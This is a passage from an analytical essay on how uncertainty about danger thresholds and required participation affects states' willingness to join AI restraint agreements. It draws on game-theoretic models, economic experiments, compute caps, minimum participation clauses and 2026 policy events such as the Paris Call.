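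A compute cap avoids waiting for test results, but its drafters have to guess how much training leads to danger. A cap of 10²⁷ is enough only if models much larger than those of 2025 would still be safe, while a cap of 10²⁴ allows for the possibility that danger might begin soon after the models of that year. The research ban in the MIRI draft goes further, on the assumption that better methods could make even permitted runs dangerous.

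Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They think monitoring can work, so they decided the extra time wasn't clearly worth losing the benefits of today's AI.

### Those who think no limit is right

Some people think AI needs no restraint of this kind, perhaps because they expect defences to improve along with attacks, as they have for many other technologies, or expect AI to help solve its own safety problems. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may remain far cheaper than any defence, and that early AI systems may be unable to solve the hardest safety problems or may not be trustworthy enough to try. These are reasons to doubt both hopes, but they don't show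 that either is wrong. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Others accept the danger but doubt that any feasible limit would prevent it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The table above supports this doubt about fixed thresholds, and the difficulty of verifying a research ban is a reason to doubt adjustable ones too. If a dangerous system will eventually run on home computers, enough restraint may be more than any government could enforce.

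In the terms of the five-state game, the first group thinks a pause is redundant and the second thinks it is a lost cause. In the game, catastrophe either happens or doesn't, but a weak limit on AI may still delay it. Even the fixed cap in the example gains three years at a factor of 10. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough, since no one knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. The second group's objection is therefore strongest if the goal is to prevent catastrophe permanently, and weaker if people can use the extra years well.

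### Changing the numbers later

This uncertainty is closer to ambiguity than to a known range. Epoch AI and Scher can each give odds for the speed of progress, but these are personal judgements, and Epoch AI says in its newsletter that its own might change from one day to the next. There are no comparable odds for the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Even the students who faced ambiguity in the laboratory knew the 13 possible thresholds and knew that theirs would not change. Governments have no such list, the threshold falls as methods improve, and a new kind of AI could make FLOP the wrong thing to count.

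The draft deals with this by making its limits easy to change. A technical body can test models that developers train with permission, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to learn what a given amount of compute now achieves. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general can immediately change the training and chip limits or the boundaries of banned research. After 30 days, the change needs approval from the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The council also holds a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

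Three years between conferences is certainly long. If a cap loosens by a factor of 10 a year, it loosens a thousandfold in that time, as much as the whole gap between the MIRI cap and the loosest one. The emergency power is fast enough, since a cap loosens by only about a fifth in 30 days, but if either government then refuses to approve a lower limit, the old one returns and keeps loosening. The earlier version would have let a majority of a 15-member council decide, after trying for 24 hours to reach consensus. Scher and colleagues value the veto because it keeps governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure, but because a fixed cap loosens over time, a government can relax the limits just by blocking a change.

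The technical body can use the tests to decide how fast to lower the cap, since they can show, for example, that 10²³ FLOP now achieves what 10²⁴ used to. But the tests cannot show how far above the cap models become dangerous, because that would require training the models the agreement is meant to prevent.

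## Does this uncertainty discourage states from joining an AI agreement?

A government invited to join an AI agreement doesn't know which other states would have to join for the agreement to work, or how low the limits would have to be. In the models, either uncertainty alone can keep the government out. Whether it does depends on how much the government values safety and what it would give up by joining, and fairly small changes in these two values can reverse the result.

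### A worked example

Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units in an AI catastrophe, and the chance of one without enough restraint is 15 percent. Successful restraint is then worth 150 units to that state. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same 15 percent in a model of two states racing to superintelligence. They base it on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, so the figure is rough. The other numbers in this example are invented.

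If a state loses 30 units by joining, mostly because AI's benefits are delayed, it needs at least a one-in-five chance of being pivotal, so full participation can hold with up to five equally likely thresholds. If losing ground to rivals raises the loss to 60 units, the state needs at least a two-in-five chance, so full participation can hold with at most two.

The limit is just as sensitive to how likely the government thinks the catastrophe is:

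| Chance of catastrophe without enough restraint | Value of success | Most thresholds at a cost of 30 | Most thresholds at a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 150 | 5 | 2 |
| 30% | 300 | 10 | 5 |
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 10 |

A government that puts the danger at 2 percent would give up 30 for a benefit worth 20 if it joined, so it stays out even if it knows how many participants are needed. Only evidence that the danger is greater can persuade it to join.

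At the other end of the table, doubt about the number of participants needed no longer discourages joining. If only ten states can build a dangerous system, that number can take at most ten values. A government that puts the danger at 30 percent, and would give up 30 by joining, can then join however unsure it is of the number. Doubt about how much restraint members must show has no such limit, because danger might begin at any of a great many levels of training compute.

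A worse catastrophe, like a more likely one, should bring more states into the agreement. But a government that comes to believe in superintelligence may also expect to gain more from having it first. If the loss from a catastrophe and what the government gives up by joining both double, the limit stays at five thresholds. Participation rises only if the government's estimate of the danger grows faster than its estimate of the gain from being first.

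### If every state has to join

If any capable state could cause the catastrophe by itself, all of them have to join, and the agreement is an assurance game. With ten such states, joining is worth 150 to each as long as the other nine join, so none gains by leaving.

The remaining doubt is about the other nine. If a government thinks that each of them will join with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is

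0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

Joining is then worth about 58 on average, which justifies a cost of 30 but not quite a cost of 60. The government has to be slightly more than 90 percent sure of each of the others to justify a cost of 60, but only 84 percent sure to justify a cost of 30.

Doubt about the threshold and doubt about the others combine in ways that are hard to guess. The next table keeps the nine others at 90 percent each and changes only what the government believes about the number needed:

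| Number of the ten states needed | Chance that this state is pivotal | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 58 |
| 9 or 10, equally likely | 39% | 58 |
| 6 to 10, equally likely | 20% | 30 |
| 6 | 0.7% | 1 |

Uncertainty about whether nine or all ten states are needed doesn't weaken a state's reason to join, because the chance that exactly eight others join happens to equal the chance that all nine do. A wider range of possible thresholds halves the value of joining. But a state has the least reason to join when it knows that six are enough, since the others will almost surely reach six without it. A government can therefore stay out because it knows the threshold is low. This matters for AI because many governments may assume that a deal between the United States and China would be enough.

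### Two states that can pause or race

The example treats rivalry as a fixed extra loss. Roussel and colleagues model the rivalry itself, between a front-runner and a laggard. Each can pause, which in their model means taking every precaution, or race. Racing improves its chance of winning, but if it wins after racing, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system.

A state that wins safely gets 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage: at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything, and at *W* = 0 both do equally well. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*. The model allows *C* to exceed 1, so that a catastrophe can be worse than victory is good. Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives four possible situations:

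- In "Preemption", the only equilibrium is for both states to race.
- In "Trust", both pausing and both racing are equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- In "Subversion", the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to catch up.
- In "Safe Harmony", the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

The parameter σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and 2.1 when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following ranges for *C* when the winner takes everything. In the last two rows, the front-runner has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and both states make the same choice.

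| Starting position | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| Level, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | – | above 2.2 |
| One ahead, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |
| One ahead, σ = 0.2 | below 0.7 | – | 0.7–1.6 | above 1.6 |

When the two states are level and racing brings a large advantage, a state that can't trust its rival should pause only if losing control would be about nine times as bad as winning would be good. When racing brings a smaller advantage, losing control need only be about twice as bad. A smaller prize also makes pausing easier to sustain. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 in the first row, the threshold at which joint pausing becomes an equilibrium drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

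In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures doubt about which state that will be and how much racing would help. The paper describes σ more broadly, as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and argues that it makes pausing the better choice in more cases because neither state can be sure a sprint would succeed. But if superintelligence were impossible, the two states would do equally well by pausing or racing, so adding that possibility makes the choice matter less without changing which option is better.

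Doubt about whether racing would benefit them can make two states more willing to pause, because the less sure they are of the benefit, the less they expect to give up. This is different from threshold uncertainty, since both states know that they must both pause to remove the danger.

The model also has little bearing on an outright ban, because even when both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, though more carefully. A state that agreed to a ban would give up the prize for as long as the ban lasted, so it might demand a higher *C* before joining.

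Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving towards the range where a pause is in their interest, because they see the danger as increasingly serious. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that year, and the network of government safety institutes that followed. Concern has clearly spread, but none of these steps required a government to give up much, so they are weak evidence of what it would give up. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes movement in the opposite direction, with the American administration shielding its AI industry from regulation and the European Union turning from safety towards competitiveness.

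Some earlier race models treat the states as being in a prisoner's dilemma, and others treat them as being in an assurance game. A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is more relevant to uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues report that in this model, competitors who know too much about one another's progress are more likely to cut corners and cause a catastrophe. So although information about the threshold may help cooperation, information about who is ahead harms it.

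### Whether members would stay

In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask whether two powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI. A secure processor on each AI chip would provide the guarantees. It could prove to other states what the chip was doing or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules.

They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1. *U* is the value of winning an unrestricted race, *p* is the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins it. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither state gains by cheating if

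*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1.

In one example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement is then stable as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, as in the worked example, the limit rises to 78 percent. The limit also depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If winning is worth 2, the limit at a 10 percent risk drops to 56 percent, slightly above even odds.

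Aarne and Petrie argue that quick detection would keep the cheat's chance near one half, because the other side could respond before it fell far behind. (They also say that cheating never pays if *p* is above 1/*U*. Their inequality actually gives 1 − 1/*U*, which is one third rather than two thirds when *U* is 1.5, so agreements are somewhat more stable than they state.)

They concede that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing the race to a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their example falls from 74 to about 68 percent.

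An agreement is harder to join than to stay in, because one state may already be well ahead. In the paper's main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse the agreement unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or the laggard offered enough concessions to make joining worth more than refusing. Here too, states know exactly who has to take part, so the leader may stay out because of its lead rather than because of uncertainty about who is needed.

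### More than two states

Roussel and colleagues leave the case of many states to future work, though they expect additional players to shrink the zone where pausing is worthwhile. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model many players in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, where AI researchers decide whether to follow ethical guidelines. A population of 100 splits into groups of up to 20. Cooperators give something up, and if too few members of a group cooperate, everyone in it risks losing some of what they have. Players tend to copy those who earn more.

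Players cooperate most in small groups, when cooperating requires little sacrifice and when they think failure is likely and serious. This again depends on their chance of being pivotal. Suppose half of each group must cooperate and, as in the worked example, cooperating means giving up a fifth of what success is worth. In a group of ten, a player's chance of being pivotal can reach 26 percent, which is enough to sustain some cooperation. In a group of twenty, it never exceeds 18 percent, so defectors always earn more. Everyone in this model knows the threshold, so group size alone causes this failure.

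LaCroix and Mohseni also find that cooperation is generally less likely when a larger share of the group must take part. This finding concerns how cooperation begins, so it is consistent with the result that nobody wants to leave an agreement that needs everyone. In a group of ten that needs only five, cooperating becomes worthwhile once about a third of the population cooperates, compared with about 84 percent if the group needs all ten. An agreement that needs every state should therefore be very hard to start, even though it should be easy to keep once all have joined.

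Their advice is to begin with small groups and modest demands, and let others copy the groups that succeed. That suits guidelines for laboratories better than a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a group that cooperates protects itself whatever the other groups do. But if a few states paused while the rest raced, they would still be exposed to the same catastrophe, and the others would see no success to copy.

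### Leaders and the rest

In most of these models, the players count equally towards the threshold, but almost every AI proposal eventually needs both the United States and China. Suppose both must pause, and the number of four other capable states that must also pause is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. If all six have joined and either the United States or China withdraws, the effort certainly fails, so the participation of each is worth the full 150. If one of the other four withdraws, the effort fails only if all four were needed, which has a one-in-five chance, so its participation is worth 30.

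Uncertainty about how many participants are needed therefore weakens the smaller states' reasons for joining far more than the leaders'. Each leader mainly needs to know whether the other leader will join. If the other four states are certain to take part and a leader loses 60 by pausing, it should pause when it sees at least a 40 percent chance that its rival will too.

The smaller states' doubt can still undo the agreement. If each of them gives up more than 30 by pausing, all four stay out. The two leaders then have a one-in-five chance of success, so pausing is worth 30 to each of them. If each leader gives up 60 by pausing, they stay out too. But unlike the players in the laboratory, the leaders may be able to keep chips from the other four. If they can, they no longer need those states to join, and pausing is again worth 150 to each leader. So threshold uncertainty should matter less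 to an AI agreement than to a climate treaty, provided the leaders trust each other enough to enforce the agreement together.

### What leaders say they are waiting for

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has stated a condition of this kind. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he supports a full pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warns against a delay by the United States alone.

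Other companies have also asked for joint action. A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI appealed for someone to slow the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would take similar steps.

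American politicians have been less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays both remarks from Reuters. It also reports the reply of Chinese experts, who see calls for a slowdown and refusals to slow down as two ways of containing China. If Chinese officials share that view, an American offer to pause may look to them like a competitive tactic.

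These conditions name one rival, China, rather than a number of states or a level of compute. There are two possible reasons to insist on China, and they are treated differently in the models. An American pause might be futile without China, because China would build the dangerous system anyway. Or China might gain an advantage while America waited. Johnson's remark clearly gives the second reason, rivalry. Amodei's condition could be based on either or both.

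The two reasons would lead to different conclusions if the United States could stop China from building superintelligence without China's agreement, for instance by cutting off its chips. Someone who opposed a pause only because they feared it would fail would then accept one, but someone who feared losing an advantage might still object, because China could gain in ordinary uses of AI. Amodei's demand for a global freeze also suggests he believes nearly everyone would have to take part. He would then have a definite view of how many participants are needed, and the remaining obstacle would be confidence that the others will join.

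Verification may be the hardest part of his condition to meet. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Inspectors might be able to address the first objection, since they can count chips and monitor their use without reading a model's weights. The second would remain even if every threshold were known. Chatham House also says that governments disagree about basic facts and lack a shared assessment of the risk. This obstacle is closer to the subject of the models, but it is mostly doubt about how serious the danger is, rather than about how many states could avert it.

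### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, might seem to test whether this uncertainty discourages states from joining. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI.

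The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent still took part in the discussions. The published declaration includes no reasons for staying out, and the obvious explanations from earlier statements don't fit well because it requires so little. Signatories promise to work on common methods for testing advanced models, publish results that aren't sensitive and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build in ways of shutting down their models and, "where appropriate", to support outside testing. Signatories don't have to pause, accept a limit on compute or open data centres to foreign inspectors.

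The declaration also doesn't depend on a threshold. It has no minimum number of members, and a shared warning or published test is useful however many others sign. A government therefore has no reason to ask whether its signature would be pivotal, so doubt about the number needed can't explain why it stayed out. Rivalry doesn't easily explain it either, since signing would hardly slow anyone down. A government might refuse because it expects a mild promise to lead to stricter ones, or because it dislikes international rules in general. Still, the absence of the two leading states suggests they would be reluctant to join a more demanding agreement, whatever its threshold.

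Threshold uncertainty would probably lead states to pledge generously and then break their word, as players who didn't know the threshold did in the Magdeburg experiment. The United States and China haven't made even the modest promises of the Paris Call. The companies have behaved more like those players, since Global Times points out that they were adding computing power and preparing new models while they called for a slowdown. But companies that feared falling behind would do the same even if they all knew exactly how many of them had to slow down.

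## How can an agreement be written when the sufficient number is unknown?

The drafters of a treaty can choose how many states must join before it takes effect. A good choice can give states a reason to join even when nobody knows how many members are needed to avert a catastrophe. The drafters can't set that number, because it depends on the technology and on what everyone else does.

### Minimum participation clauses

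A minimum participation clause is a treaty rule that obligations bind only once a stated number or share of states has joined. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports that almost all environmental treaties have one. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances. A convention protecting the North-East Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties to join.

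The example of the five states shows what such a clause does. Suppose safety is worth 10 to each state, pausing lowers a state's payoff by 3, and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Without a treaty nobody pauses, because each pause adds only a one-in-five chance of escape, which is worth 2 to the state that pauses. Suppose instead that a treaty binds its signatories only if all five sign. A state that refuses avoids the loss of 3, but it releases the other four, who then don't pause either, so the chance of escape falls from certainty to zero. Each state therefore gets 7 if all five sign and nothing if it refuses.

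More generally, if the minimum is *k* and exactly *k* states have signed, each has reason to stay as long as

v × (probability that *k* participants are enough) ≥ c.

Without the clause, the condition uses the probability that the threshold is exactly *k*. For four states in the example, that probability is 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for the one used with the clause. The clause makes the treaty depend on every signatory, even though no one knows whose participation is needed to avert the danger.

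It also protects states that sign early, because nobody has to pause if too few others follow. An early signatory could still pause in vain if enough states sign to start the treaty but too few to avert the catastrophe. With a minimum of three, that would happen two times in five.

A clause setting a minimum number of participants can work even when states disagree about the threshold. In an earlier example, two of the five states were sure that three pauses were enough, the other three were sure that all five were needed, and nobody paused. If the minimum is five, all of them can sign. The two optimists think that number is needlessly high, but they still have a reason to sign because there is no treaty if either refuses.

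All this depends on states believing that the others will stick to the minimum. Suppose one of the five refuses to join. The other four would each get 5 if they lowered the minimum to four and went ahead, and nothing if they gave up. The state that refused would then get 8 instead of the 7 it would get by joining, so it will refuse if it expects the others to go ahead. A member has the same temptation to leave after the treaty takes effect, unless the obligations lapse when membership falls below the minimum. The others would be reluctant to let them lapse, for the same reason that Barrett's signatories could not credibly threaten to let the catastrophe happen.

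### Choosing the number

States usually set the minimum level of participation themselves. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model this in three stages. Countries first agree on the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their actions. In the model, only some countries join, and the minimum keeps the treaty stable. Countries that don't intend to sign still agree to the minimum because they too benefit from what the members do.

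McEvoy and colleagues simplify the first stage by assuming that states vote before they know who will join, and that each thinks it has the same chance of being a member as any other. In the five-state example, a state's average payoff then depends on the minimum as follows:

| Minimum | Threshold known to be 3 | Threshold anywhere from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

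States that know the threshold should choose three, but states that don't should choose five, because each additional member makes success more likely and the members share the cost. When voting, a state in effect applies the group's test instead of its own. It favours another member if that member would have more than a 6 percent chance of being pivotal (McBride's c/(nv)), whereas a state deciding alone whether to pause needs a 30 percent chance of being pivotal itself.

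McEvoy and colleagues tested this kind of rule on 72 people in groups of six, which stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, members voted on a minimum while watching one another's votes, and the most popular number won. They then decided whether to join, and could see how many others already had. Joining cost 10 and paid everyone in the group about 4.5. In half the groups all six contributions were useful, and in the other half only the first three were.

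| | Six contributions useful | Three contributions useful |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group adopted the best minimum | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| How often enough players then joined | 95% | 47% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When three members were enough, each would have earned 13.5 by joining, compared with 10 if the agreement failed, while the three who stayed out would have earned 23.5. Many players preferred to block the agreement. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked it had voted for a minimum of three in the same round. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the blocking to a dislike of earning less than the free riders, which would also explain why groups in this half of the experiment sometimes required all six to join.

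Each column covers only six groups, so the 120 rounds are far from independent observations. The players also knew how many contributions were useful. Still, the earnings in the first column compare well with the 22 to 60.5 percent that McEvoy and colleagues cite from similar experiments without such a vote.

Both uncertainty and fairness therefore favour a high minimum. The drawback is that each state gets a veto. If ten states are each 90 percent likely to be willing to sign, independently of one another, a treaty that needs all ten has a 35 percent chance of taking effect, and one that needs eight has a 93 percent chance. Eight may not be enough, but eight members can at least press the other two to join.

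Drafters must also decide what to count. The middle-power plan counts GDP and population, which are poor measures of control over AI chips. Counting computing power could still leave out China. On Epoch AI's estimates, the United States and all other countries except China account for about 90 percent of the computing power added since 2022, so a treaty that required 85 percent could take effect without China. If two states are indispensable, it is simpler to name them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and also needed 40 other countries to join. McEvoy and colleagues write that it needed all five nuclear powers of the time, but it took effect in 1970, and France and China did not join until 1992.

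Drafters have to set a minimum level of participation before the treaty starts, whatever they count toward it. Compute limits can be revised as evidence comes in, but by the time members learn that the minimum was too low, the treaty has already taken effect with too few participants.

### A convention that needs five

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a treaty on AI with a minimum participation clause. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three of the organisation's member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024).

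The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force. Three of these had to come from member states of the Council of Europe, because the European Union isn't one.

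The low minimum of five ratifications suits a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, because a country that protects its own citizens' rights does some good however many others do the same. The minimum is not an estimate of how many countries it takes to make AI safe. Ratifying first also required little of the European Union, since it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act.

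The slow ratification is weak evidence about clauses in general, because parliaments take time and none of the signatories faces a catastrophe if the convention is late. But the text does show that a clause settles little. Any party can leave on three to four months' notice, and nothing in the final clauses ends the treaty if fewer than five remain. China, which did not help draft the convention, can join only after it takes effect, by invitation and with the consent of every existing party.

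### Getting restraint back

A clause in the agreement can delay the sacrifice until enough states have joined. A refund lets participants make the sacrifice first and recover it if the effort fails, as fund drives often do.

In Barbieri and Malueg's model, players offer money for a project of unknown cost. If the offers cover the cost, the project goes ahead, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Suppose the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and an upper limit at least as high as the project's value to the whole group. A player who values the project at *v*, and expects the others to offer *K* in total, should then offer

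(v − K)/2,

or nothing if *K* exceeds *v*.

Suppose five players each value the project at 10 and it may cost anything up to 50. Without refunds, each unit a player offers raises that player's expected benefit by only 0.2, so nobody offers anything. With refunds, each offers about 1.67, for a total of 8.3 and a 17 percent chance of success. Barbieri and Malueg prove that the game with refunds has only one equilibrium, so the players can't all end up offering nothing just because each expects the others to. They also prove that this equilibrium is inefficient. The players in this example would do better if they could all commit to offering 5, which would give them an even chance of success. Adding players hardly helps, because in this simple case the total never exceeds 10, the project's value to one player.

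The same logic carries over to the five states, which either pause or don't. If a state gets back the cost of its pause whenever the effort fails, it should join if its chance of being pivotal is at least c/v times the overall chance of success. With a threshold anywhere from one to five, this gives:

| Cost of a pause | No refund | Full refund after failure | Treaty that needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
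| 4.5 | 0 pause | 2 pause, 40% chance of success | 5 pause |
| 3 | 0 pause | 3 pause, 60% chance of success | 5 pause |
| 1.5 | 5 pause | 5 pause | 5 pause |

A partial refund helps less. If a pause costs 3 and a state can recover only 2, two states pause instead of three.

This kind of refund depends on someone finding out that the effort has failed while there is still something to return. In a fund drive, the organisers see the bill and can tell whether they have raised enough. But a state that paused AI development and suffered the catastrophe anyway would gain nothing from permission to start again. A refund can be reliable only if it depends on something visible, such as the number of members, and then it works much like a minimum participation clause. McEvoy and colleagues liken their game, in which nobody paid unless enough joined, to experiments with money-back guarantees. However,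 their players knew how many members were enough, so the results don't show how people would respond to a refund when the threshold is unknown.

Some forms of AI restraint are easier to reverse than others. A government can let companies resume training on chips that have stood idle, or move chips out of a monitored facility. It can lift an export ban, though former customers may have found other suppliers by then. It cannot recover the months its companies lost to rivals, or take back what it showed inspectors. Destroying chips and closing the factories that make them, which Scher and colleagues considered, would take a decade or more to undo.

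This suggests that states could begin with measures they can reverse, such as registering chips and moving them into monitored facilities, and leave the more burdensome ones until enough members have joined. But restraint that is easy to reverse also protects the members less. Unlike a refund in a fund drive, which harms nobody, reversing restraint in an AI agreement means resuming the development that members feared, perhaps just as an outsider is getting close to a dangerous system. The MIRI draft makes restraint harder to reverse by requiring a departing member to help disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. This makes a departure less dangerous for the remaining members, but it also makes joining riskier for each state.

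### Pledges under review

An agreement can also set no minimum and let each state choose its own contribution, which the other states then review. In Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge-and-review experiment, when students graded one another, their targets and pledges rose more clearly than their contributions.

Barrett and Dannenberg's analysis of individual choices helps to explain why more ambitious targets raised contributions so little. The group's target was the median of the players' proposals. Grading right after the pledges, or at the very end, raised proposals by about 13 chips, from an average of 79 out of 100. Where the target was 10 chips higher, each player pledged about two chips more. Where the others pledged one chip more on average, a player expected about half a chip more from them, and players gave about three quarters of a chip for each additional chip they expected. Multiplied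 together, these effects mean that a target 13 chips higher led each player to give roughly one more chip out of 20. Players also gave about 0.3 chips more for each extra chip they had pledged, which adds a little less than one chip. Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of grading on contributions. The indirect effects may be overstated, because people who expect a lot of others and pledge a lot may already be more cooperative.

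Players also graded themselves more leniently than the others did. On the German scale, where 1 is best, those graded at the end gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received an average of 3.6 from the others. A government that thinks it has done its share is unlikely to do more just because others disagree.

The experiment favored pledge and review because everyone pledged in the same chips, which made pledges easy to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries stated their pledges before the Paris conference in such different terms that it was hard to tell whether similar countries were making similar sacrifices. AI pledges could be even harder to compare if one government promised a cap on training compute and another promised more testing. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures.

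### When every member adds some safety

In the pledge-and-review game, each chip after the fiftieth cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, so success did not depend on reaching a single number. Real agreements could work this way too. If one more country keeps its companies' models safe from theft, shares warnings about accidents or slows its own development, the danger may fall a little or arrive a little later, even if many others do nothing.

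When benefits rise gradually, effort is seldom wasted, but people can still free ride. In the game, each costly chip above 50 cost its buyer €1 and was worth €0.45 to every player, or €2.25 to the group of five. Each player would have ended with €24 if all five gave everything, but with only €14.50 if nobody gave anything. The players were therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and only 11 of the 39 groups gave enough to have at least an even chance of avoiding the loss.

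An agreement of this kind will hold without enforcement only if its measures are undemanding enough to be worthwhile for each member alone. Suppose that each state values safety at 10, and that a state loses 0.05 by sharing warnings but cuts the risk by one percentage point, which it values at 0.1. All five states should share warnings, whatever they believe about the threshold and about one another, and the risk falls by five points. A pause would cut the risk ten times as much, which is worth 1 to the state, but the state would lose 2 by pausing, so no state pauses. Agreements built from undemanding measures are therefore reliable but shallow, and many of the promises in the Paris Call fit this description.

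A minimum participation clause can deepen an agreement. If each pause cuts the risk by ten points and the treaty binds only when all five states have signed, a state gets a payoff of 3 by signing and nothing by refusing. The states need to agree on roughly how much each pause helps, but they don't need to know how many pauses would guarantee safety. They would still have to deal with members who leave or who hold out for a lower minimum.

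The agreement needs to give countries incentives to join and stay. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of a very uncertain threshold does not deter countries, so governments need enforcement such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. They also favour agreements on individual gases and sectors, because countries can coordinate on these more easily than on total emissions.
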